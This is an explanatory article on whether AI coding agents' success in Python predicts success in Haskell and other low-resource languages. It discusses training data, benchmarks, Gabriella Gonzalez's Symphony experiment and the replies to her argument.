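# Does an AI coding agent's success in one programming language predict success in another?

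## How models learn programming languages, and what it means for skill to carry over

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs, read the results and try again. Agents are usually better at writing programming languages that have more public code to train on. Languages with a great deal of it, such as Python and JavaScript, are called high-resource. Those with far less, such as Haskell, OCaml and Julia, are called low-resource, though there is no fixed cutoff between the two.

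Whether success in one language predicts success in another is now part of a wider dispute about whether models generalise beyond their training data. In March 2026 the Haskell programmer Gabriella Gonzalez took agents' trouble with Haskell as a sign that they do not do so reliably. Others blame the mix of training data, or the tests. Knowing how a model learns to write Haskell helps in judging between these explanations.

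### Pre-training

A model first learns programming languages in pre-training. Its developers collect an enormous amount of text and code, split it into tokens (short fragments, often a word or part of one), and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. They then adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next, and repeat this trillions of times. The model learns Python's grammar from examples, without being given a set of rules. After training on millions of Python files, it assigns a high probability to a colon at the end of a function's first line, because those lines nearly always ended with one.

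Most companies do not publish their training data, so researchers rely on open collections. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one in unusual detail. The Stack v2 holds public code in 619 languages, and for training Lozhkov and colleagues added discussions of bugs, proposed code changes with their reviews, documentation, Wikipedia and about 11 million questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. A model trained on this data therefore learns about a language from prose as well as code. The prose probably covers languages unevenly too. Lozhkov and colleagues list the Python and Julia package archives as sources of documentation but not Hackage, the Haskell archive, though the general documentation sites on their list may fill some of that gap.

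The amount of code varies widely between languages. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10 of the 619 languages in The Stack v2 make up over 90% of it, and that it has about 200 GB of Python but only 2 GB of Julia. For a second measure, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, counted the public repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub in July 2025.

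| Language | Code in The Stack v2's training set (GB) | Public GitHub repositories, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 199.68 | 18,700,000 |
| Python | 191.61 | 21,500,000 |
| R | 19.05 | 981,000 |
| Lua | 15.22 | 517,000 |
| Haskell | 4.17 | 155,000 |
| Julia | 1.83 | 81,000 |

Haskell's 4.17 GB is about 0.2% of the training code in the 32 popular languages that Lozhkov and colleagues list. Haskell's share of the larger collection they drew that code from is only about 0.08%, largely because more than a third of that collection is HTML, the markup behind web pages. Python has about 46 times as many gigabytes as Haskell and 139 times as many repositories. The two ratios were measured at different dates, and neither describes the private training mix of any current commercial model.

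Even a low-resource language can have a lot of code. At the speed of ordinary prose, a person would need about sixteen years to read 4.17 GB of Haskell, working eight hours a day. Giagnorio and colleagues reserve the term "no-resource" for languages such as MoonBit, which had 400 repositories in all.

Newer data is still unevenly spread across languages. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (2026) covers 224 million repositories in 770 languages, but the company lists among the dataset's biases that widely used languages are "heavily overrepresented relative to niche languages".

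### Post-training and agents

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, developers teach it to do so by training it on chosen examples of requests and good responses. For code, they often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward if an automatic check, such as a test suite, passes.

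*Agnostics* is a system of this kind, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow. For each problem the model writes 32 candidate programs. The system runs each of them and assigns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the program gives the right output on every test input, and 0 if it does not. It then scores each program against its own group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If 8 of the 32 programs pass, the mean is 0.25, and each passing program scores about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes the token choices in the passing programs more likely and those in the failing programs less likely. If all 32 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore needs some skill in the language before training, but Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found that a starting success rate of 0.09% was enough.

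A procedure like this can work for nearly any language that a computer can run. But somebody has to write the tasks, install the tools and make sure the checks are sound, and Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues note that people with the expertise are hard to find for rarer languages. Post-training therefore tends to favour the same languages as pre-training. Related data sets are similarly uneven. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) describes about 2 million code changes for "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and post-training. They cover 12 languages, with Python the largest at 19% and no Haskell. *SWE-Trail* (2026), a project for training coding agents, based its training data on 300 tasks, of which nearly one-third were in Python, three were in C and none were in Ruby.

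How people use a model matters as much as how they trained it. In a single-shot test, the model writes its answer once, without running it, so one misplaced bracket lowers its score as much as completely misunderstanding the problem. An agent works inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, a workspace and rules for submitting work. If the compiler (the program that checks code and translates it for the machine) rejects a line, the agent can read the error message, change the line and try again. A model that makes many small slips in Haskell could therefore do very badly in a single-shot test but work competently as an agent.

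### One function in two languages

Here is a function that counts how often each word occurs in a text, first in Python:

```python
def count_words(text):
    counts = {}
    for word in text.split():
        counts[word] = counts.get(word, 0) + 1
    return counts
```

And in Haskell:

```haskell
import qualified Data.Map.Strict as Map

countWords :: String -> Map.Map String Int
countWords text = foldr addWord Map.empty (words text)
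  where
    addWord word counts = Map.insertWith (+) word 1 counts
```

Counting words takes the same algorithm in Python and Haskell. The program splits the text into words, starts with an empty tally, and adds one to a word's count each time it appears. Someone who has worked this out for Python does not have to work it out again for Haskell. This is the main reason to expect transfer, meaning improvement in one language that comes from training or skill in another. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes a task in which the model GPT-5.4 had to add two signed numbers in Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language. The model wrote a program to generate the Brainfuck code, with separate versions in Python, JavaScript and Rust. All three versions compared the sizes of the numbers and then added or subtracted, and they differed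 only in syntax.

The rules of the two languages differ much more than the punctuation suggests. Haskell is a general-purpose language from 1990, and two of its features matter here. The first is static type checking. Every expression has a type, such as whole number or text, and the compiler rejects the program before it runs if the types do not fit together. The line with the double colon specifies a table that links text to whole numbers. If a programmer writes `"1"`, which is text, where the function has `1`, the program will not compile. In Python, the same mistake causes no problem until the program reaches that line, and none at all if the text is empty.

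The other feature is purity. A Haskell function can only compute a result from its inputs. It cannot alter a variable or print something as it runs, and code that interacts with the outside world, such as by reading a line from the keyboard, is marked in its type. So Haskell has no direct equivalent of the Python line that changes `counts` in place. `Map.insertWith` leaves the old tally as it was and returns a new one, and `foldr` passes the tally from word to word. The algorithm and the language's rules are not entirely separate here, because a programmer who thinks in loops and updates has to change the method as well as the syntax.

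Writing a program also requires knowing facts about the specific language. In Haskell, the table is in a module named `Data.Map.Strict`, and the function that updates it is `insertWith`, which takes its arguments in a particular order. Nobody could deduce the name `insertWith` from Haskell's grammar. They have to have seen it or look it up. R, a language for statistics, has three ways to read input, but only one works however the program is run, so Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues put the right command in the model's instructions. For Fortran and OCaml, they showed faulty programs to a stronger model and asked it for advice. Their request separated algorithmic skill from knowledge of the language, much as this section does: "Ignore algorithmic mistakes, and focus on my misconceptions about Fortran."

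Facts also go out of date. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that a model trained on code from 2023 lacks information about newer frameworks, language versions and programming interfaces. An agent with access to the documentation can often look up what is missing in a minute, but a model in a single-shot test has to guess.

A model can fail to write a working Haskell program for different reasons. If it lacks the algorithm, it will probably fail in Python too. If it has the algorithm but gets a library name wrong, the failure is weak evidence about its reasoning. Most benchmarks record only whether the program passed, so their results don't distinguish these cases.

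### What pass@1 measures

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's first answer passes all the tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) popularised the measure with 164 hand-written Python problems, each with several tests.

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a first answer can be lucky or unlucky. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by drawing many answers to each problem. If $c$ of $n$ answers pass, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers drawn from them passes is

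$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and for $k = 1$ this is just $c/n$. In a worked case from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 answers pass, which gives a pass@1 of 0.25. With ten tries allowed the figure rises above 0.9. The number of tries can matter as much as the choice of model.

An average over problems also hides how much a model's chance of success varies from one problem to another. Chen and colleagues show three sample problems on which their model's chances of passing on the first try were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A benchmark made up of these three problems would give a pass@1 of about 36%.

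### Two meanings of "predict"

To ask whether success in Python predicts success in Haskell is to ask one of two questions, and people often slide between them.

In one sense, skill carries over if the models that rank high in Python also rank high in Haskell. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% in Python and 50%, 40% and 30% in Haskell. The ranking is the same in both languages, so someone choosing a model for Haskell could safely pick the one with the best Python score. That model would still fail half the time in Haskell.

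The other question is whether a model that solves a problem in Python also solves the same problem in Haskell. Overall scores cannot answer this. If a model solves seven problems out of ten in each language, it may have solved the same seven both times, or the two sets may share as few as four. With an overlap of four, the model solves in Haskell four of the seven problems it solved in Python and all three that it failed, so it is less likely to solve a problem in Haskell if it solved that problem in Python. Gonzalez's argument depends mostly on this second question, since the argument concerns what one agent can do when the language changes.

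Checking whether a model can solve the same problem in different languages requires results for each problem. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 current models on 99 problems in seven mainstream languages, with one attempt per problem in each language. In 89.2% of the 1,287 pairings of a model with a problem, the model succeeded in all seven languages, and in 10.3% it succeeded in some and failed in others. These mixed results don't necessarily show that skill failed to carry over, because chance alone could produce a similar figure. A model with a 98.5% chance of passing in every language would still fail in at least one of the seven about 10% of the time. Rua and colleagues list chance among the possible causes, along with language-specific mistakes and time limits that slower languages exceed. Distinguishing chance from a real weakness requires repeated attempts at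 the same problem in each language. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, for example, drew 20 answers per problem when they tested their models.

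## The argument that failure in Haskell shows unreliable generalisation

Gonzalez makes this argument in a footnote to *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, published on her blog, Haskell for all, on 17 March 2026. The post is mainly about specifications, the documents that describe what a program should do. Some advocates of coding agents say that people can now write a specification in English and leave the code to an agent. Gonzalez thinks that a specification precise enough for this to work reliably has to become code, or something very close to it. She tried the method in Haskell, using a specification from OpenAI.

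### The Symphony experiment

The specification was for Symphony, a program that assigns work to coding agents. As Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) explain in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, Symphony watches a team's task list in the task tracker Linear, creates a separate workspace for each open task, and starts a session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work on it. OpenAI released Symphony in early March 2026, according to Alex66's (2026) analysis of the code on a forum for the programming language Elixir. The release included the specification and a finished version in Elixir. OpenAI's instructions suggested that readers ask their favourite agent to build another version in a language of their choice.

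Gonzalez gave the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Haskell program it wrote had several bugs, which she had to prompt Claude to fix. Once the error messages stopped, she tried the program on a sample ticket to create a new blank git repository, with no GitHub project needed. A programmer can do this with one short command. The Codex session meant to do it "just spun silently without making any progress".

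### From one failure to a general claim

Gonzalez writes in the footnote that people often tell her she would get better results in a more mainstream language. She answers that if an agent has difficulty with Haskell, "that suggests agents aren't capable of reliably generalizing beyond their training data".

Gonzalez went further in a Hacker News discussion of *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*. Another user had asked whether most standard software is now a permutation of things that people have already built. If so, an agent would seldom need to do more than rearrange its training data. Gonzalez replied that "it's not even clear that agents can reliably permute their training data". She argued that an agent that can't "consistently apply concepts learned in one language" when writing another may not be good at rearranging what it has seen either.

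This second claim fits the Haskell case better than the footnote does. Haskell is in the training data of every major model, since even the open collection described earlier has more than 4 GB of it. Hacker News user debugnik similarly commented that the model was trained on nearly all public Haskell code. An agent building Symphony in Haskell has been trained on both the language and most of the techniques, though perhaps not together.

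Gonzalez does not spell out every step. With the missing ones filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The hard part of programming, which is working out what the program should do and how its parts fit together, is largely the same in every language.
2. Agents have learned to do this in mainstream languages, and they have also seen a lot of Haskell.
3. If they reliably carried over what they had learned, they would do about as well in Haskell as in mainstream languages.
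4. They do worse in Haskell.
5. Moving a familiar idea into a language the agent has already seen is one of the easier kinds of generalisation. An agent that is unreliable at this will also be unreliable in cases that its training data does not cover.
6. Therefore, agents cannot reliably generalise beyond their training data.

The footnote is stronger than it first looks because the people Gonzalez was answering had already granted the fourth premise. If they are right that Claude Code would have built a working Symphony in Python, then the same agent with the same specification succeeds or fails depending on the language, and some of its skill has not carried over. If they are wrong and it would have failed in Python too, then the choice of Haskell doesn't excuse the failure.

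In the second case, though, we can't learn anything about differences between languages from the failure. In signa11's thread, the user graemep thought this case applied and doubted that a mainstream language would have helped, having seen language models write plenty of bad Python, even for simple programs with detailed instructions.

Other users supported the first two premises by comparing agents with experienced programmers. Frieren wrote that a developer who knows C++, Java and Haskell can successfully rewrite a program from one of them in another by taking the general idea from the first version and expressing it in the second language. cassianoleal argued that experienced engineers pick up new languages quickly by applying concepts and algorithms they already know, so a model trained on at least as many languages should be able to do the same. Both were replying to the objection that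 a programmer who had only ever used Python would struggle with Haskell too. They answered that the model, unlike that programmer, has been trained on many languages.

In *Haskell 💜 Vibes*, a discussion on the language's community forum, a Haskell programmer also complained that Claude's Haskell at work was "unabstracted". It used `foldr`, the function in the word-counting example above, but never some of the language's more abstract tools. Such code may run without problems, so it counts as "difficulty" only in a broader sense than the failure of Gonzalez's program.

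### What "reliably" adds

If the conclusion left out the word "reliably", a single good Haskell program from an agent could refute it, as long as the program was not copied from the training data. Gonzalez accepts that such successes happen, but said on Hacker News that they are "not something we can take for granted". Her claim is about how often agents succeed, so a few impressive examples cannot settle it.

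Some of Gonzalez's supporters drop the qualifier about reliability, which makes the claim much stronger. cassianoleal, for example, claims that a model that cannot generalise to an unknown language can only reproduce what is already in its training data. One clear counterexample would refute this. Gonzalez's version is modest enough that another user, lukan, agreed with it, arguing that if agents could generalise reliably, "we would have a strong general intelligence by now".

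However, the modest version needs a success rate that counts as reliable, and Gonzalez does not give one. Succeeding nine times out of ten might be enough for a hobby project but not for running a payroll. The claim also needs a comparison between languages. If an agent often fails in Python, the language it has been trained on most, its failures in Haskell may have the same cause.

### How much the Haskell run can show

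Claude Code built Symphony in Haskell once, and the result did not work. If it normally succeeded at this 99% of the time, it would fail only one run in 100, so Gonzalez's result is fairly strong evidence against that degree of reliability. But a single failure doesn't show that the agent is worse in Haskell than in other languages. An agent that succeeded 70% of the time in every language would fail three runs in ten in Haskell and just as many in Python.

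Gonzalez reports no runs in a mainstream language. Without them, more runs in Haskell could not show whether the agent is weak in general or generalises badly. If its true success rates were 90% in Python and 50% in Haskell, a standard calculation suggests that about 20 runs in each language would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In the body of the post, Gonzalez blames the failure on the specification rather than on Haskell. She calls the specification "slop" and suspects that an AI wrote it. She concludes that "garbage in, garbage out" applies, and that no agent can reliably supply the clarity that a document lacks. If she is right, Claude Code would probably have had trouble in Python as well. In the footnote, she explains the failure differently, but the more the specification was to blame, the weaker the run is as evidence about languages.

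She makes a similar observation about YAML, a common format for configuration files. Although YAML has an extremely detailed specification and a suite of tests, the vast majority of programs that read it don't fully follow the specification, she notes. Many of those programs are older than coding agents, so human programmers evidently get long specifications wrong too, in many languages.

In one respect, Symphony is a good test of her argument. She complains that the specification is full of code in disguise, and quotes several passages to prove it. One is the formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed job, in thousandths of a second:

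$$\text{delay} = \min(10000 \times 2^{\text{attempt}-1},\ \text{maximum})$$

The wait is 10 seconds after the first failure, then 20, then 40, up to a limit that is normally five minutes. This rule is the same in any programming language. Another passage lists the steps for starting the service, under a heading that describes the algorithms as "language-agnostic". Because so much of the design was already settled, Claude Code's job was closer to translation than most programming is, and a test of the first premise needs a translation task.

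Nobody has shown that the translation caused the failure. The Haskell program was already running when Gonzalez tried the sample ticket, so the compiler had accepted it, and the last failure was not one of the type errors that Haskell is known for. It also involved two agents, because Claude Code had written the program and the program had then started Codex. The fault could have been in the Haskell code, the settings, Codex or the specification. For example, Symphony's specification lets each version have its own rules for when an agent must ask a person for approval, and a session waiting on a request that nobody could see might look like one that was spinning silently. That is a guess, but Gonzalez does not report a diagnosis that would rule it out.

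She did publish the code, along with the history of Claude's fixes. Three days after her post, a reader in a Haskell chat channel called the code "okayish" but could not tell how much of it she had needed to fix (*Logs*, 2026).

### How OpenAI's own versions were written

OpenAI's finished version of Symphony might seem to be direct evidence against Gonzalez's argument. It is written in Elixir, which Kotliarskyi and colleagues also call "relatively niche" and which shares an important restriction with Haskell, that data cannot be changed in place. They report that "Codex built the Elixir implementation in one shot". They then had Codex build Symphony in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, and say that it succeeded in every one.

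Elixir also suits this particular program unusually well. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a podcast interview, OpenAI's Ryan Lopopolo said that the model chose Elixir because the language comes with tools for starting and supervising many processes at once. That is most of what Symphony does, so Codex could use built-in tools for parts of the job that it would have had to put together itself in many other languages. Elixir also has nothing as strict as Haskell's type checking.

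The specification suited Codex too. According to Lopopolo, one Codex session wrote it, using his team's private code as a reference, and a separate session built the program from it. Another session compared the result with the original and revised the specification to bring the next attempt closer. The team repeated this until a session could reproduce the system faithfully from the specification.

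A loop like this removes the gaps that cause trouble for Codex, but it can leave gaps that Codex happens to fill correctly by habit. A different agent might fill those gaps differently, so Claude Code could have failed where Codex succeeded even if both had been writing Python. OpenAI's team also kept revising the specification and the Elixir program after the first build, and used the versions in the other five languages to find ambiguities, whereas Gonzalez used the published document as it was.

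Kotliarskyi and colleagues do not say how they judged success, or how many corrections each version needed. Gonzalez's program failed to complete a specific ticket. Some of OpenAI's versions might have failed it too, or her program might have passed whatever checks OpenAI used. The Elixir result makes it harder to argue that agents can build something like Symphony only in the most popular languages. But it can't replace the missing comparison, because the agent, the language and the test of success all differ from hers.

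### Attempts to repeat it

Gonzalez invited readers to try the exercise if they thought she "held it wrong". None of the public rebuilds that Kotliarskyi and colleagues list is such an attempt. They date from 6 to 8 March, more than a week before her post, and none of their makers mentions Haskell. One person built a version in Go. Another told an agent to add a version to an existing Elixir application, and reported that the agent produced a full dashboard on the first try.

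The most relevant is by Mert Koseoglu, who rebuilt Symphony from the specification with Claude Code. If that version works, the specification was not too closely fitted to Codex for Claude Code to use, which makes Haskell a somewhat more plausible cause of the failure in Gonzalez's run. But Koseoglu does not say in the short announcement how many fixes the program needed. OpenAI was also choosing examples to celebrate, and people whose agents failed had less reason to post about it.

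A fair repeat would not be difficult to set up. Someone would have Claude Code implement the same specification in Haskell and in Python, about 20 times each, with the same limit on corrections, and then try every finished program on the same tickets. Recording where each program failed would matter as much as counting the failures. If the Python versions completed Gonzalez's ticket and the Haskell versions stalled because of mistakes in their Haskell code, she would have the evidence her fourth premise lacks.

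## The reply that the failure reflects training data and test conditions

Many people who disagree with Gonzalez accept that agents write better Python than Haskell, but think she is wrong about the cause. They don't all propose the same cause, and some of their replies are compatible with much more of her argument than others.

### Use a more common language

Gonzalez's footnote is a response to the advice to use a mainstream language because agents have seen more code in those languages. The Python developer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *A Language For Agents*, agrees that an agent obviously does much better in a language it knows from training. He now often writes JavaScript where he would once have used Python, because he finds agents better at TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking.

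Python has plenty of public code, so the amount of code can't be Ronacher's only reason for switching. The blog post *AI Makes Golang One of the Best Languages* suggests consistency as another factor. It argues that agents do best in languages where most programmers do things the same way, whereas Python has dozens of competing tools for managing a project.

The advice may be good whatever explains the failure. But anyone who offers it as an answer to Gonzalez accepts her fourth premise, that agents do worse in Haskell, and so accepts that some of what an agent can do in Python doesn't carry over to Haskell. This leaves open whether the missing part matters. An agent could carry over everything it knows about algorithms and design and still do worse in Haskell because it knows fewer facts about the language.

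### Missing facts

On this view, the model can work out what a program should do but was trained on too little Haskell to reproduce all the names and type rules it needs. If that is the whole problem, Gonzalez is wrong to assume, in her third premise, that an agent whose skill carried over would do about as well in Haskell.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from OCaml, a low-resource language that also has strict type checking. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) gave five models 100 programming-contest problems to solve in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The models worked as agents and had a script that ran all the tests. Gemma 4, a small model from Google, did much worse in OCaml than in the other languages. Wu and colleagues re-ran every version of every program Gemma had written and found that 92% of the failed OCaml versions did not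 compile, while the other 8% compiled but gave wrong answers. On one problem, Gemma kept returning to the same type errors and sometimes wrote out identical code again. Once it identified the error, the program passed every test with its algorithm unchanged.

On that problem, Gemma had the right algorithm and lacked only some knowledge of OCaml. The 92% figure doesn't show how often this was true, because a program that doesn't compile can't be run to test its algorithm. Gemma also had access to the compiler's error messages after every attempt. A programmer with good general debugging skills would probably have made better use of them, so Gemma seems to have lacked more than knowledge of OCaml.

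People who blame scarce data sometimes hold a view close to Gonzalez's. Alex Gu, a doctoral student at MIT, led *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025), which treats low-resource languages as one of the field's open challenges. Gu said in an interview for IBM, reported by Brodsky in *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*, that these languages are relatively rare in the training data. Working in them therefore depends more on "extrapolating to unseen data and domains (generalization)", which is often harder than writing code similar to what the model has seen. Gonzalez could accept Gu's explanation that scarce data causes trouble because models are worse at generalising than at repeating.

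### What developers reward

Another reply is that the amount of public code in a language no longer explains much about how well an agent writes it. In the Hacker News discussion of Gonzalez's post, one user pointed out that developers now post-train models heavily on code and mathematics, and doubted that anyone could infer much about a model's behaviour from its pre-training data alone. If so, an agent may be poor at Haskell mainly because its developers rewarded it for solving Python tasks and rarely gave it Haskell ones.

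The amount of public code in a language does seem to be a poor guide to how well models perform in it in some cases. In *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, Elixir's creator, José Valim (2026), cites a study by the Chinese company Tencent in which models completed more of the tasks in Elixir than in any of 19 other languages, most of which presumably have more public code. But comparing completion rates is only fair if the tasks were equally hard in every language.

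The reply is difficult to test on commercial agents, because their developers rarely publish what they rewarded. It also requires that skill carry over only partly between languages. If rewards for Python tasks improved a model's Haskell as much as its Python, leaving Haskell out of post-training would do no harm. Someone who blames the choice of rewards is therefore saying that the failure reflects a company's priorities rather than a limit of the technology, and that the company could fix it by adding Haskell tasks. That may well be right, but Gonzalez's claim is about what agents can do now, and having to train a model separately for each language is roughly what she means by not generalising.

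### A stronger model with better tools

Another user in the same discussion recommended picking a good model, letting it choose its own tools and then judging again. *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), had expressed a similar view eight days before Gonzalez's post. Willison thinks models clearly gave better help with Python and JavaScript than with other languages "a couple of years ago", but he is not sure this still holds for the latest models in good harnesses. He reports excellent results from telling agents to read the help pages of tools he has just written. In his experience, agents can also work with private libraries, because they study the existing code and then test their own.

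Willison's examples are mostly new tools and libraries, which an agent can use without learning a new grammar or type system. Ronacher's experience with whole languages is more mixed. He finds agents "passable" in Zig, a language that is changing quickly and seems scarce in their training data, as long as he points them to the right documentation. Models have learned Swift well, but he says agents struggle with Apple's painful tools for building Mac and iPhone apps. An agent can therefore fail in a language for reasons that have little to do with the language or the training data.

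Wu and colleagues' results support a moderate version of this reply. Each of the five models had similar success rates across languages, except that Gemma had trouble with OCaml. But for the same problem, the three open-weight models used between 1.44 and 1.69 times as many output tokens in OCaml as in Python. With a tighter limit on time or money, some of the successful OCaml attempts would probably have failed.

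Gonzalez's claim is about agents, so a success that depends on a compiler and documentation counts against it as much as one from memory. Her own run is harder to explain by a lack of tools, because Claude Code can run a compiler and read the errors. But she doesn't say which model it was using, and a stronger model might have done better.

### What happens when people switch languages

Some people compare agents with human programmers. Few would conclude that a Python programmer can't generalise just because they struggled with Haskell, so something must be wrong with the same argument when it is applied to agents.

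Research confirms that switching languages is harder for experienced programmers than its reputation suggests. In *Here We Go Again*, Shrestha, Botta and colleagues (2020) examined 450 Stack Overflow questions in which a programmer related one language to another, 30 for each of 15 language pairs. In 276 of them, or 61%, the programmer had made a wrong assumption based on the language they already knew, which Shrestha and colleagues call interference. They warn that this doesn't mean programmers are wrong 61% of the time, and people who post questions are likely to be those who got stuck. Interference evidently occurs even between similar languages. Java and Kotlin, which are closely related, had the most wrong assumptions of any pair, in 24 of 30 posts.

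They also interviewed 16 professionals with 5 to 31 years of experience who had recently started on a new language. Some of the trouble was minor. One scientist who had moved from R to Python kept forgetting that Python's lists start at 0 instead of 1. But a C# programmer learning Rust found that it did not allow familiar solutions, and "had to rethink the problem and re-implement it". *The Usability of Advanced Type Systems* (2023) similarly describes how experienced programmers have to give up common patterns when they learn Rust. These cases count against Gonzalez's first premise, that the hard part of programming is largely the same in every language, and against her supporters' confidence that a good developer can simply re-express a program in another language. Someone used to Python's loops and updates has to make a similar adjustment to write Haskell.

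Knowing one language also helps people learn another. *It's Like Python But* (2018) calls this help positive transfer and calls interference negative transfer. It presents a tool that teaches R to Python programmers by pointing out which ideas they can reuse and which will mislead them. Shrestha and colleagues mention an older experiment with people who knew Lisp, Pascal and Prolog, in which solving a problem in one language made it easier to learn another.

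Language models show interference too. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) gives the example of rounding −5.5 to a whole number. Python's rounding function returns −6 and Java's returns −5, although the two agree on most inputs, so a model that applies one language's rule in the other will write a program that runs but is occasionally wrong. Such a model carries over too much from the other language, whereas Gonzalez complains that agents carry over too little. Either fault would lower an agent's score in Haskell, but only carrying over too little suggests that the agent failed to learn anything general from Python.

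The comparison with people has limits. The professionals in the interviews were new to their languages, while models have trained on gigabytes of Haskell. A closer human equivalent would be someone who had read an enormous amount of Haskell but practised mostly in Python, and Shrestha and colleagues interviewed nobody like that. They also found that small differences, such as where list indexing starts, mainly caused trouble early on and that programmers could resolve them. A model does not normally learn from its own sessions unless someone retrains it or saves notes for it to read, so it can make the same mistake in Haskell every time. The human evidence shows that someone can have a good deal of general skill and still struggle in one language, but it doesn't show that agents have that skill or use it reliably.

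### The bias towards mainstream languages

Whichever side is right about the cause, the tilt towards mainstream languages also affects testing, which researchers mostly do in Python. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found 409 that use Python, 229 that use Java and 160 that use C++. They give Python's share as 71.5%, but 409 of 672 is about 61%, and their figure would fit a total of 572. Coverage is broadening, and they counted 56 new benchmarks for Rust in 2024 and 2025 after only a few in earlier years. But developers will still see little sign in most published scores if their model gets worse at Haskell.

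Models also choose Python when nobody asks for it. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took tasks from six benchmarks, removed any that named a programming language, and asked each model for three solutions per task. Depending on the model, 90% to 97% of the tasks had at least one solution in Python.

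Python is a reasonable choice for many small tasks, so Twist and colleagues also described five projects for which it is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. They asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each project. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), JavaScript was the most common in eight, and no model ever used Rust. When the researchers asked the models to rank the best languages for the same projects, the models often recommended more suitable languages than they used. Their top recommendation matched the language they used most in only seven of the 40 cases.

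Twist and colleagues doubt that the amount of public code fully explains the preference for Python. Python only recently became the most used language on GitHub, so they suspect that model developers favour it when choosing training data or during post-training. The Stack v2's training set, which has slightly more Java than Python, is consistent with this. But a small lead in the data could also produce a near-total preference. If Python is only somewhat more likely than Java at the start of an answer, a model that usually picks the most likely continuation will still write Python nearly every time.

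These eight models are now old, but newer agents have a similar habit. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code carry out research projects in 13 areas of computer science. For their experiments, the agents wrote only Python and shell scripts (lists of commands for the operating system), even in operating-system research, where C or C++ would be more common.

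An agent that always starts in Python may do so from habit and still write good Haskell when someone asks for it. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four agents on small choices within Python, such as how to name the fields in a web service's replies. The agents made the same default choices in 359 of 360 runs when they had no existing code to follow, but when all the existing code did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360. The experiment did not cover the choice of language, but it shows that even a nearly universal default can be easy to override.

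The preference can still do harm, because people who leave the choice of language to the agent may get slower or less secure software than they needed. Twist and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which models learn from code that earlier models wrote and popular languages become even more dominant. The mismatch between the models' advice and their code also lends Gonzalez some support, because the models seem to have identified a suitable language when giving advice but not used it when writing the program.

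### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

Part of the dispute is about words, such as how often an agent must succeed to count as reliable. Experiments could settle much of the rest:

- Do current agents still do worse in Haskell than in Python, given the same problems and tools? Gonzalez thinks so, as do the people who advise her to switch languages. Willison doubts that mainstream languages still have much of an advantage with the best agents.
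- What goes wrong when an agent fails in Haskell? If it only lacks facts about the language, most failures should be compile errors and wrong names, and documentation should prevent many of them. If it can't apply what it learned elsewhere, its Haskell programs should also contain more faulty logic than its Python programs, even when they compile.
- Can an agent pick up a language it has hardly seen from a manual and error messages? Gonzalez's argument implies that it will be even less reliable there than in Haskell. Those who credit tools and documentation expect it to manage.
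- Does training a model in one language improve its work in others? The more it does, the harder it is to blame failures in Haskell on a shortage of Haskell tasks in post-training.
- Does an agent that solves a problem in Haskell once keep solving it on repeated attempts, and when someone changes the details? Gonzalez accepts that agents sometimes succeed, so only repeated runs can test her claim.

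## Whether scores in Python predict scores in other languages

The first of these disagreements is the easiest to test, by giving a model the same problems in Python and in other languages and comparing the scores. The results depend heavily on the model. Some models write Rust about as well as Python, but at least one that is strong in Python can barely write Rust. The gaps are much smaller for good agents that can run their own programs, at least on small tasks.

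### Setting the same problem in every language

If a benchmark uses different problems for each language, a low score in Rust may only mean that the Rust problems were harder. In 2022, researchers began to address this by translating Python benchmarks into other languages. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example called MultiPL-E, which consists of two sets of short Python exercises translated into 19 languages. One set was Chen and colleagues' 164 problems.

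Translating an exercise also means translating its tests. A Python test can check in one line that `binomial_coeff(5, 2)` equals 10, but the Java version takes several lines. The translators need separate rules for every language, and a mistake in a rule makes correct programs fail.

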